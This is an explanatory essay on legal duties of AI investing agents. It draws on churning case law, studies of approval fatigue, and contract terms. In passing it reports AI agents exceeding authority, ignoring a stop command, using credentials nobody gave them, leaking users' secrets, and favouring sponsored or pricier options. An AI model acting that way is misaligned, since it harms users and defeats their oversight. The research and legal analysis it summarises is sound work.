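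The other experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), is closer to Dana's situation. It gave 400 people an AI recommendation for a pension portfolio. People whose first choice was far from the recommendation generally made a final choice that was almost as far from it. Neither the choice of AI model nor a written rationale made a detectable difference.

Salvi and colleagues' participants may have been easier to influence than Dana because they had less reason to care which book they got, and because the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Dana might not buy whatever her agent suggests, and people who think the duties begin when the agent gains discretion are right that her chance to refuse has some value. But even if most users ignore a biased recommendation, the provider is still disloyal to those who follow it.

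### Harmless answers and free speech

Critics can object that a duty on all advice would cover a huge number of harmless conversations. If Dana asks what a bond is, she wants information, and a company that had to study her finances first might refuse to answer. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it treated Christopher Lowe's newsletters differently from personal advice.

The force of this objection depends on the rule. If nobody has paid for the answer, a ban on kickbacks doesn't burden the company, and a disclosure rule gives it nothing to disclose. A positive duty to serve the user's interest is more demanding, which is a good reason to limit it to companies that have undertaken to advise someone personally.

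The duty might also restrict speech. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told Maryland legislators that a bill regulating any chatbot output that "relates to" certain topics was probably too broad to be constitutional. The group called the law unsettled and thought a state would be safest regulating demonstrably harmful outputs that a company was unlikely to claim as its own speech. Supporters of loyalty can answer that a ban on secret payments applies whatever the topic or opinion. The Federal Trade Commission's guidelines already call for disclosing connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. A rule requiring a chatbot to give the best possible answer about retirement would be harder to defend, because a regulator would have to judge the answer itself.

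A duty to serve users could also make agents overbearing. If Dana wants to put $1,000 into a risky stock for fun, an agent that puts her financial interest first might refuse to buy it. Erickson thinks the agent should warn her and then respect her choice, as a good adviser would, and should refuse only in extreme cases.

Erickson answers companies that call the standard impractical by saying that lawyers and doctors already meet it. The comparison is imperfect because clients generally pay their lawyers, while many people use chatbots for free. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. If a company could take no money from sponsors, it might have to charge users or offer them less. Requiring only disclosure would let it keep the ads but would protect users less.

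### A promise the software may not keep

The word "fiduciary" could mislead users. Dana might stop checking an agent's recommendations if its provider advertised it as legally loyal. Yet when Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case. A provider could therefore promise loyalty in good faith, instruct its model accordingly, and still serve users worse than if it had done neither.

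Researchers are still working out how to build and test loyal systems. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) presents a paper by Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross proposing a research agenda for turning fiduciary standards into something AI systems can follow. NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* describes research on how to verify that AI systems meet agents' duties. Loyal Agent Evals, a legal test suite, used 40 scenarios about duties to consumers in its April 2026 run.

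Owens and Law reply that if companies can't make their agents act in good faith for users, that is a reason not to deploy them. This is persuasive for conflicts a company chooses. Dana's provider, for example, knows whether it accepted the $180 and can decline it without understanding how its model works. The reply is less persuasive for subtle biases that nobody intended and tests may miss. For those, a duty to test the agent and correct any bias found is more realistic than a guarantee, and it would fit Erickson's allowance for honest mistakes.

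### What credentials still change

An agent with access to private data can develop a bias even when no sponsor is involved. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents with access to a user's emails and personal profile chose flights, health insurance and graduate programs. Eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some did this when the user had asked for the cheapest option, so the pattern can't be fully explained by the possibility that wealthier people may sometimes want a better flight.

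Neither disclosure nor a ban on payments would have prevented this, because nobody paid the agents to do it. A positive duty to serve the user could cover it. Hiding financial details from the agents largely removed the difference, while hiding other details left it unchanged or made it up to 40 percent larger for insurance. Dana's provider can't hide her financial details, because the agent has to see her balances to keep a 60/40 mix. A read-only token is therefore enough to create a new risk, and the provider's duties should include testing for it.

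When an agent has permission to trade, the user loses the chance to refuse its recommendation. Roy Ka-Wei Lee points out in The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) that an agent may spend users' money before they realize anything is wrong. Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers like Dana, and a fifth of them follow the recommendation to buy the expensive fund, losing a total of $1.8 million a year. If the agents can trade without asking, all 10,000 customers could own the fund within hours and lose $9 million a year, five times as much.

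The remedies also have to change. If the provider has only given disloyal advice, it could pay back Dana's extra fees, give up what the fund company paid it and correct the recommendation. If its agent made the switch in her brokerage account, the provider may also need to reverse the trade and cover her tax on any fund the agent sold at a profit. Dana would need records showing that the agent chose the fund and why.

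Dana is unlikely to sue over $900, and she may never learn about the payment. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, even if Congress gave users the right to bring them. They want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission when a consumer's agent acts without authorization, causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. The FTC could then add up losses too small for any one customer to pursue.

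## Does the user's approval keep the agent under the user's control?

When Dana's agent asks for approval before every trade, the tool view and the discretion test both treat her click as her decision. If that were always right, a provider could avoid the broader duties that come with discretion by adding an "Approve" button, even if it sent Dana so many requests that she stopped reading them.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem when customers sued human brokers over trades the customers had approved.

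### Customers who said yes to every trade

Churning is excessive trading by a broker who wants the commissions. A customer who sues for it generally has to prove that the trading was excessive for the customer's goals, that the broker controlled it, and that the broker either intended fraud or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests. A broker with formal discretion clearly has control, but it is harder to say who has control when the customer approves each trade.

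In the Fourth Circuit case *Carras v. Burns* (1975), Bill and Helen Carras, a brother and sister, managed their late father's estate. Its main asset was a Merrill Lynch account with over $1 million in stocks and a debt of about $553,000. Bill approved every transaction, and Merrill Lynch sent a confirmation slip for each one. The account had already lost most of its value in a falling market when trading sped up in June 1970. There were 108 trades in June and early July, many in and out of the same stocks. A Merrill Lynch supervisor wrote to warn the executors that they might be overtrading. The account had about $14,000 left when it closed in October.

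The trial judge had told the jury that the churning claim could succeed only if the executors were unable to manage the account and had also given the broker complete control. The appeals court disagreed, because a customer's inability to manage an account can itself be evidence that the broker controls it. Control depends on whether the customer "can independently evaluate his broker's suggestions" with the information available. A customer who can keeps control even when he follows those suggestions.

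The court ordered a new trial without deciding who had controlled the account. The evidence conflicted. Helen had never bought or sold a share on her own, but Bill had held a similar account for ten years, and the broker testified that Bill picked the stocks, often against his advice.

In *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co* (1980), the Ninth Circuit held that a broker has enough control over an account to support a claim of excessive trading "when the client routinely follows the recommendations of the broker." Samuel Mihara, an engineer with a master's degree, gave the firm $30,000 to invest on its broker's recommendations, subject to his approval. In 1971, the account held half its securities for 15 days or less, and its purchases ran at an annual rate of 9.3 times the average amount invested. Courts and commentators had suggested that a rate of six was a sign of excessive trading. By May 1973,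 Mihara had lost $46,464. A jury awarded him $24,600 in compensation, plus punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

Dean Witter pointed out that Mihara had received a confirmation slip for every trade. The judges answered that a customer can learn from such slips what the broker bought and at what price, but not that the trading as a whole is excessive.

Two years later, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against a customer in *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs & Co* (1982). Merrill Follansbee was a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree who lost much of an inheritance. He recorded every trade, valued his portfolio each week and went to about two-thirds of his broker's weekly investment seminars. He suggested stocks for the broker to look into and sometimes turned down the broker's ideas. He also put $10,000 into a cattle-feeding venture against the broker's advice,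 after misstating his tax bracket so that the broker would let him.

The trial judge had found that the broker controlled the account, but the appeals court reversed. The judges reasoned that people don't stay with a broker they distrust, so a customer's usually following the advice proves little about control. They asked whether the customer had "sufficient intelligence and understanding to evaluate the broker's recommendations" and to reject an unsuitable one. They read *Mihara* narrowly, as an application of an earlier case about Mrs. Hecht, a former housekeeper who had inherited a small fortune and knew nothing about the commodities her broker traded for her.

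The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Mihara had invested for ten years before he met the broker, and one of his former brokers testified that Mihara knew the market well. If the only issue had been whether he was capable of refusing, he might well have lost. The rulings may differ because Follansbee pushed for much of the trading himself, whereas Mihara followed recommendations and complained about the results.

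*Carras* remains influential. Feikens used its definition of churning when he ruled against Sheldon Leib, who had also approved every trade. The SEC cited the case in a churning opinion about four decades later.

These cases establish that a customer's approval doesn't by itself determine who controls an account. They don't make an AI provider liable for churning, however, because the provider may earn nothing from extra trades, and Dana would still have to prove fraud or recklessness.

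The form of the approval also matters. According to a FINRA hearing panel, many brokerage firms send customers with heavily traded accounts letters asking them to confirm that they approved the activity. The panel called these "happiness" letters. Two letters in evidence in that case were more useful. In one, the broker Raymond James told a customer that 73 trades over three months had cost $5,602.47 in commissions and produced a loss. A customer can sign a happiness letter without learning anything, but these totals show the combined cost and result of the trades, which 73 separate slips would not.

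### What people do with approval requests

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from software development, where agents were first widely used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

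Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well enough for code, because a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but it is riskier for trades, which Dana can't undo.

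Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

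Anthropic was explaining why an automated check would replace most of these requests, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people perform. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Dana would probably be more careful with her savings, though she is less likely to give the fiftieth request of the week the same attention as the first.

People outside the software industry don't seem to do much better when nothing real is at stake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. One group, which had to approve or deny every action, approved 40 percent of these extra ones. About a third of the group let the agent buy one of the extras, a $25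 airport lounge pass. Members of the group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about eight seconds each.

Participants in another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could let the agent go ahead, require it to ask first or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the agent asked about. Yan did not assign people to this group at random, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a person can decide that an unrequested phone call to the airport is a good idea.

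Participants in every group reported a high level of control, so Dana's feeling that she is in charge is poor evidence that she is.

The wording of an approval request can greatly affect whether the user stays in control of the agent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

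Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. The table leaves out the format that added only the technical details of the action.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
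| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each format. The larger improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

Dana could run into the same problem with her rule against holding more than $2,000 of any one stock. If she already owns $1,600 of a stock and the agent asks, "Buy $600 of this stock?", the purchase would take her to $2,200 and break the rule, even though $600 looks fine by itself. A request that showed the new total beside her limit would let her catch the mistake without remembering every earlier trade.

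Poor approval requests also lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files.

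An agent that learns from past approvals could further weaken the user's control. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. If the agent took 40 quick approvals as a sign of trust and asked less often, it would protect the user less just when they had stopped paying attention.

Anthropic and Perplexity both told US standards officials that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued that agents should ask a person about only the more important or uncertain actions. A company that has taken this position publicly would have trouble claiming in court that a click proves its customer made a decision.

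### Agents that don't ask

Even a careful user can't refuse a trade that the agent never mentions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether AI models ask for approval when they are supposed to. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a model negotiates for a simulated user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Suppose the user is selling a bicycle. The model may accept $300 or more on its own, must ask before accepting less than $300, and must never accept less than $250. If it accepts $270 without asking, it exceeds its authority, even if the user would have said yes.

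The benchmark tests each model against seven bargaining tactics used by the other side in each of 252 situations. The tactics include making a very low offer and hiding an instruction to the model in a message. In 30 percent of the situations, the user sets a stricter limit partway through. The program that plays the other side exploits anything the model reveals.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Depending on the model, they accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. Among deals reached after the user had tightened the limit, 13 percent met the old limit but not the new one. Many models also told the other side the lowest offer the user would take. Overall, 48 percent of the deals involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

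These rates don't predict how Dana's agent would behave. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and the tested models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. But the task was possible, since a simple program that followed fixed rules never exceeded its authority and succeeded in 92 percent of the negotiations.

Liu also tested code that blocked one model from taking binding steps the user had not approved. It prevented nearly all the unauthorized deals, though the model still revealed users' secrets. For Dana, this means a broker's system that holds each order until she approves it is much safer than an instruction telling the agent to ask. Robinhood customers who don't yet have the approval setting have only the instruction.

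The researcher whose agent deleted emails also had only an instruction to ask for her approval, which the agent didn't follow. Yan adds that the agent kept going after the researcher told it to stop, so interruption, which experienced users rely on, failed too.

Newer models may be more reliable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in 3.1 to 39 percent of test scenarios, recent Claude models used credentials or files that nobody had given them. The newest model was at the low end of that range.

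An agent can also respect every permission and still do more than the user wanted, as several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents look for other ways to finish the job. If Dana turns down an expensive fund, the agent may propose a similar one, and she has to notice that the two are alike.

Regulators have begun to list these problems. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 guidance to brokerage firms, names several risks of AI agents besides exceeding the user's authority:

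- They may act without human validation and approval.
- Their reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can easily trace or explain the result.
- They may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that a specialized task requires.
- Badly designed rewards may lead them to make decisions that hurt investors.

FINRA adds that agents share the general weaknesses of generative AI, such as made-up facts and bias. Its advice on human oversight doesn't specify what the person has to see or how long they should take. Ruppert, who repeats the list, says his comments create no new requirements.

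### Forty approvals in a week

A court or regulator could decide whether Dana's approvals were real decisions by looking at four things, most of which the provider's own records would show:

- What the agent showed her, including the effect of each trade on her limits and on the account as a whole.
- How much time she had, and how much she used.
- How often she refused or changed a proposal.
- Whether she could judge the proposals.

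The last comes from *Carras* and *Follansbee*. *Mihara* supports the first, because the customer couldn't see the overall pattern of trading from his confirmation slips, and the third, because he routinely followed his broker's advice.

Suppose Dana lets the agent propose trades in her $20,000 brokerage account. In one week, it proposes 20 sales and 20 purchases of $600 each. The table shows two ways the week could go.

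| | Dana clicks through | Dana decides |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | The name of the investment and the amount | The order, the reason for it, the new stock and bond mix, and the week's total trades and costs |
| Time | About 8 seconds each, or just over 5 minutes in all | About 33 seconds each, or 22 minutes in all |
| Response | Approves all 40 | Approves 31, changes 3 and refuses 6 |
| Ability to judge | Can't say what most of the funds hold | Can explain how a trade helps or hurts her 60/40 mix |

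In the first case, the agent controls the account in practice, and its provider should owe the duties that come with discretion. In the second, Dana resembles Follansbee, and she is responsible for the trades even if they turn out badly.

Only the second Dana can see that the trading is excessive. The week's purchases total $12,000. At that pace, a year's purchases would be about 31 times the value of the account, which is five times the level courts have treated as a warning sign. Keeping a 60/40 mix doesn't require so many trades. If each trade costs 0.1 percent because of the gap between buying and selling prices, Dana loses 60 cents per trade, which few people would notice. Over a year, the losses add up to about $1,250, more than the $900 she hoped to save by switching to a cheaper fund.

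Most real weeks would fall between these two. Suppose Dana sees all the relevant information and takes her time, but refuses nothing. She may have stopped thinking, or the agent may make good proposals. Even if 2 percent of its proposals were bad, a week of 40 would have a 45 percent chance of containing no bad ones. Her refusal rate therefore means little by itself, at least over a short period.

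A provider could get better evidence by copying Anthropic's experiment. If customers consented in advance, it could occasionally show them a plainly wrong order that can't execute, such as one that breaks the customer's own limit, and record how many refuse it. If 10,000 customers each received one and only 1,360 refused, the same rate as in Anthropic's study, the provider would know that its approval step wasn't working. A regulator could ask for that figure without investigating any individual customer.

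Ability is the hardest part to measure. A provider can't interview every customer, and a short quiz at sign-up would show only what Dana knew that day. The test in *Follansbee* is whether a customer is capable of saying no, but a capable customer may still approve something without checking it. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and most of them presumably could have recognized a dangerous command if they had read it carefully, but they didn't use that ability. What Dana did should therefore count at least as much as what she could have done.

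Defenders of the tool view can answer that adults are responsible for what they approve. People who sign a contract without reading it are generally bound by it, and Dana could have read the requests. This argument is persuasive if she receives three clear requests a week, but much less so if she receives 40 vague ones, because the provider decides how often its software requests approval and what the requests contain. A human broker would need hours on the phone to get 40 approvals, while the provider can send 40 requests through its software with almost no effort.

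Even if the provider were treated as the one in control, it would not have to repay everything Dana lost. In *Carras*, the court limited damages for churning to costs such as commissions, service charges and taxes, because nobody could work out what the account would otherwise have been worth. Under that approach, Dana could recover her $24 in trading costs for the week and any tax the trades caused, but not a loss from a fall in the whole market. However, the court ruled that any doubt about whether a particular trade was excessive should count against the broker.

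The provider could avoid most of this by asking Dana about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approved nearly every individual action but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. Dana's agent could propose selling $4,800 of one named fund and buying another, then make both trades after one approval. The decision would be hers if the plan specified the funds and amounts, but approving a plan to "rebalance as needed" would be the kind of open-ended approval that ESMA refuses to count.

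## Which company owes the duties, and can its terms remove them?

Even if a court agrees that Dana's agent overstepped, she has to find a company that is legally responsible. A single trade usually involves at least three companies, and each may have terms that leave her with the loss.

Suppose Dana pays a start-up $20 a month for an investing agent. The start-up built the agent on a general-purpose model that it rents from a developer, and Dana has given the agent a token to trade in her brokerage account. Stocks have risen above 60 percent of her portfolio, so the agent orders the sale of $4,800 of a stock fund to buy bonds with the proceeds. The broker's confirmation is slow to arrive, so the agent treats the order as failed and sends it again. The broker fills both orders, selling $9,600 of the fund. If stocks rise 10 percent before Dana notices, the second sale costs her $480, plus tax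 on any profit.

### Who could have stopped the second order

| | What they know | What they control | What they earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves for many customers, but probably not Dana's limits | The model's training and when to replace it | A few cents for running the model |
| Start-up that deploys the agent | Dana's instruction, her balances and every step the agent took | The choice of model, its hidden instructions and the checks on each order | $20 a month, plus anything fund companies pay |
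| Broker | Both orders and when they arrived, but not what Dana told the agent | What the token allows and whether to fill an order | Payments from the trading firms it sends orders to |
| Dana | What she wants and how much she can afford to lose | The instruction, the limits and whether to disconnect | The gains, minus the losses |

ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) divides control in much the same way and suggests that duties should fall on whoever can control the risk. For the second order, that could be any of the three companies.

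The argument for putting duties on the developer is that the developer can correct a fault once for everybody. If the model tends to repeat an action when a reply is late, thousands of agents may share the problem, and the start-up can't retrain the model. The law firm ZwillGen adds that a developer's choices about what to reward in training can make an agent disloyal before any customer uses it. The firm believes that developers owe end users no fiduciary duty today, but it points to ERISA, the pension law, as a precedent for imposing one on a company that has no direct contract with the people it affects.

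That comparison works poorly for a general-purpose model, because a developer that rents the same model to a recipe website doesn't control Dana's account and can't enforce a limit it has never seen. A duty to test the model for dangerous behavior and warn the companies that build on it would suit the developer better than a duty to look after Dana.

That second duty fits the start-up best. The start-up decided that the model could trade, and it could have made its software check whether the first order had gone through before sending another. Dana also paid it to do this job, so Marks's test, which depends on what a company has undertaken to do, would probably assign the duty to the start-up too. But the start-up may not be able to pay. If the same fault cost 10,000 customers $480 each, it would owe $4.8 million, twice what those customers pay it in a year. It would need insurance, or a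 contract that makes the developer share the cost.

The broker probably has more money, and it is the last company that can stop a bad order. The SEC's rule for brokers with direct market access requires controls against duplicate orders. But customers sometimes place the same order twice on purpose, and the broker doesn't know that Dana wanted a 60/40 mix. The broker can fairly be held responsible for catching orders that look wrong, but much less so for judging whether an ordinary-looking order serves her.

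Dana could also have protected herself by setting a $5,000 monthly limit in the token, which would have made the second sale fail. That is a good reason for her to bear losses that come from her choice of limits, but she had no way to know how the agent would react to a slow confirmation.

Sometimes one company has two of these roles. If Dana connects Claude to her broker herself, the developer also supplies the agent, instead of a start-up. If a broker runs an agent inside its own app, the broker is also the deployer. In both cases, the company has the knowledge and control that go with the second role, so there is little reason to excuse it from that role's duties.

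A company might instead name a human adviser as the person responsible. ZwillGen warns that one adviser could nominally supervise 10,000 AI-managed accounts. An adviser who checked every account in an eight-hour day would have just under three seconds for each.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Seven House Democrats asked the SEC on June 23, 2026, how the law divides these responsibilities. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), complains that brokers' disclaimers leave it uncertain who is legally responsible, and that AI firms have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework." The lawmakers put 13 questions to the agency and asked for written answers by July 31. Five of them bear directly on who owes what:

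- When would an AI agent or its developer have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser?
- Would the people who provide or control an agent have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of any of its obligations?
- What liability do developers have when their agents trade on their own for ordinary investors?
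- Does the SEC have enough authority to deal with the risks, or does Congress need to act?

The SEC does not appear to have published a reply.

Existing rules partly answer the question about brokers. Regulation Best Interest, which the lawmakers mention, covers a broker's recommendations, so it probably doesn't cover a trade that an outside agent picks. But a broker's duties to seek best execution and keep records come from handling the order, so they should apply no matter who chose the trade.

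The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which the agency withdrew in 2025. That proposal covered brokers and advisers, so reviving it would do little about a start-up that is neither.

SEC Chairman Atkins had given a general answer before the letter, speaking for himself and not for the agency. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy." This principle fits a broker that offers its own agent, but a broker whose customer brings one from elsewhere can say that it did not deploy the agent.

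In October, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That suggests the agency expects registered advisers to work from their existing duties. The director's statement doesn't settle whether the start-up needs to register.

### Passive software and software that decides

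Regulators' staff have been more specific about software that passes along crypto orders. On March 17, 2026, CFTC staff said that, subject to ten conditions, they would not recommend enforcement against the crypto wallet maker Phantom for failing to register as an introducing broker, a firm that takes customers' orders and sends them to another firm. According to Katten, Phantom's software would let users send their own orders, and the company would not generate "buy" or "sell" signals or use discretion over where the orders went or how they were carried out.

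On April 13, SEC staff described when companies can offer an interface for trading crypto securities without registering as brokers. The conditions include limits on discretion, compensation and solicitation, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). Fenwick's *Wallet to Wall Street* interprets both documents as relying on the technology provider being passive.

Dana's agent worked out how much to sell and sent the order itself, so it is not passive. The start-up could not use this reasoning even if it traded only crypto. But a company outside an exemption has not necessarily broken the law, because a regulator would still have to show that it meets the definition of a broker or an adviser.

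The CFTC is openly undecided about more autonomous software. In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a public forum on AI and agentic finance. At the forum on October 28, CFTC chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on its owner's crypto and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used it to ask whether developers should register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He promised a "grounded" approach and invited the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

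FINRA's latest advice to brokerage firms came out on December 7. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA suggests giving AI agents narrow access, keeping detailed logs, making clear who can shut the agents down, and keeping them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes.

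That advice seems to be about agents that firms use in their own work. If it applied to customers' agents, a broker following it could offer only recommendations and draft orders. A cautious broker may therefore bar its own agents from a trading system that its customers' agents use every day. One can defend this difference because customers can choose to take risks with their own money, but a duplicate order is equally dangerous whichever agent places it.

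The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those include the Consumer Duty, which requires authorized firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Like its US counterparts, the duty applies only to companies already within the regulated system.

### What the AI companies' terms provide

Until regulators decide, the companies' own terms matter a lot. Loyal Agent Evals reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on April 19, 2026, and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty or care to the user. All four warned users about relying on the output, disclaimed warranties and limited the company's liability. More expensive plans generally allowed more use of the model without changing these terms.

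The consumer terms mostly don't deny that the company is the user's legal agent. OpenAI's agreement with business customers says that the two sides "are not legal partners or agents", but its consumer terms for ChatGPT that took effect in January 2026 have no such sentence. Dana therefore has some basis to argue that the company agreed to act for her, although she might collect little because of the limits on liability.

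These are the developers' terms, but the start-up writes its own contract with Dana and can promise her more than the developer promises the start-up. If she connects Claude to her broker directly, she has no such contract.

### Waivers that the law refuses

A contract can legitimately narrow a company's duties considerably. Agency law lets Dana consent to a particular conflict of interest once she knows the facts. She and the start-up can also define the job. If they agree that the agent will rebalance only her brokerage account, the start-up doesn't have to monitor the fees in her retirement plan. Limiting the job in this way is very different from taking on the whole job while disclaiming any duty to do it honestly.

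Section 215 of the Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser and an informed client can shape the fiduciary duty by agreeing on what services the adviser will provide, but they can't waive the duty. The SEC would reject a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, or a blanket waiver of all conflicts of interest.

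An adviser can be penalized for such a term even if nobody tries to enforce it. A "hedge clause" limits the adviser's liability and may lead clients to think they have lost rights that the law doesn't let them give up, so they may never complain. The SEC wrote in 2019 that few, if any, hedge clauses would be acceptable in a contract with a retail client.

The SEC acted on that view in January 2026 against two advisers with the same parent company. Vigilant's *Custody Rule Violations and Compliance Gaps Drive SEC Order* (2026) reports that the advisers' contracts implied narrower fiduciary duties, or wider protection from liability, than the law allows. One adviser paid $85,000 and the other $65,000. The penalties also covered missing custody examinations, weak compliance policies and contracts that let the firms transfer clients without proper consent, so the amounts don't show what the penalty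 would be for misleading clauses alone.

Other laws similarly protect the duties they impose. The Securities Exchange Act voids agreements to waive compliance with its rules for brokers, and ERISA generally voids terms that excuse a pension fiduciary from liability.

All of these laws protect duties that already exist. A start-up that isn't an adviser has no adviser's duties for section 215 to preserve, so its disclaimer may accurately describe its legal position. But if the start-up sells personalized investment advice, a disclaimer can't change its legal position.

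Someone would have to prove that, and Dana has little reason to try. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an adviser's contract and recover what they paid, but can't sue for damages. She might get back up to $240 for a year's subscription, but not the $480 she lost. State law may give her a better claim. Many state courts won't enforce a waiver that covers gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, but a repeated order is more likely to be ordinary carelessness, and courts may well enforce a limit on liability for that.

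UK law protects consumers from a careless provider even if no financial regulator supervises it. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, any business that sells a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill. The business can't exclude liability for failing to, or cap that liability below the price the consumer paid. A cap above the price has to be fair. This part of the Act would help a consumer more with the duplicate order than with a secret commission, because it covers how well a business does the work rather than whose interests it serves.

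### Workday and the job applicants

A US federal court has let a discrimination case proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software was its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in the Northern District of California. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down.

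The discrimination laws Mobley relied on cover employers' agents as well as employers. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent, because employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and recommend. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't take on that role, even if an employer uses one to sort applicants. In May 2025, Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

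Dana can use the case to answer a company that calls itself a mere supplier of tools, because Lin looked at the task customers had delegated, and Dana has delegated the choice of trades. The case also fits the view that software can't be a legal agent, since the alleged agent was Workday, not its program.

But Workday's customers were the employers, not Mobley, and they are the ones in Dana's position. The law already forbade the employers to discriminate against applicants, and Lin extended that duty to the company that did some of their hiring. She did not consider what Workday owed the employers, such as whether it had to be loyal to them or follow their instructions. If Dana's agent cheated another investor, that investor might be able to use *Mobley* against the start-up, but Dana's own claim for $480 depends on what an agent owes the person it acts for.

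### A contract that accepts the duties

The start-up could settle that question by promising to be Dana's agent. Loyal Agents' draft *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, which accompanies Loyal Agent Evals, shows what such terms might look like. It makes the provider "the actual legal agent" and treats the software as part of the provider's service. The provider takes on duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, as well as a primary duty to carry out the user's valid instructions. When the user revokes access, the provider has 60 seconds to end it.

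The draft also divides the losses:

| What went wrong | Who is liable under the draft | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond its authority, or the provider failed to enforce a limit | Provider | The duplicate sale |
| The agent stayed within its authority | User | A permitted stock that falls in price |
| The agent misread an ambiguous instruction | Both | Applying the 60/40 mix to each account when Dana meant the total |

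The last row could cause plenty of disputes, because Dana's instructions are full of such gaps and the draft gives no formula for sharing the loss. The provider has a duty to flag ambiguities before doing anything irreversible, so if it could have asked her a simple question and didn't, it should pay the larger share.

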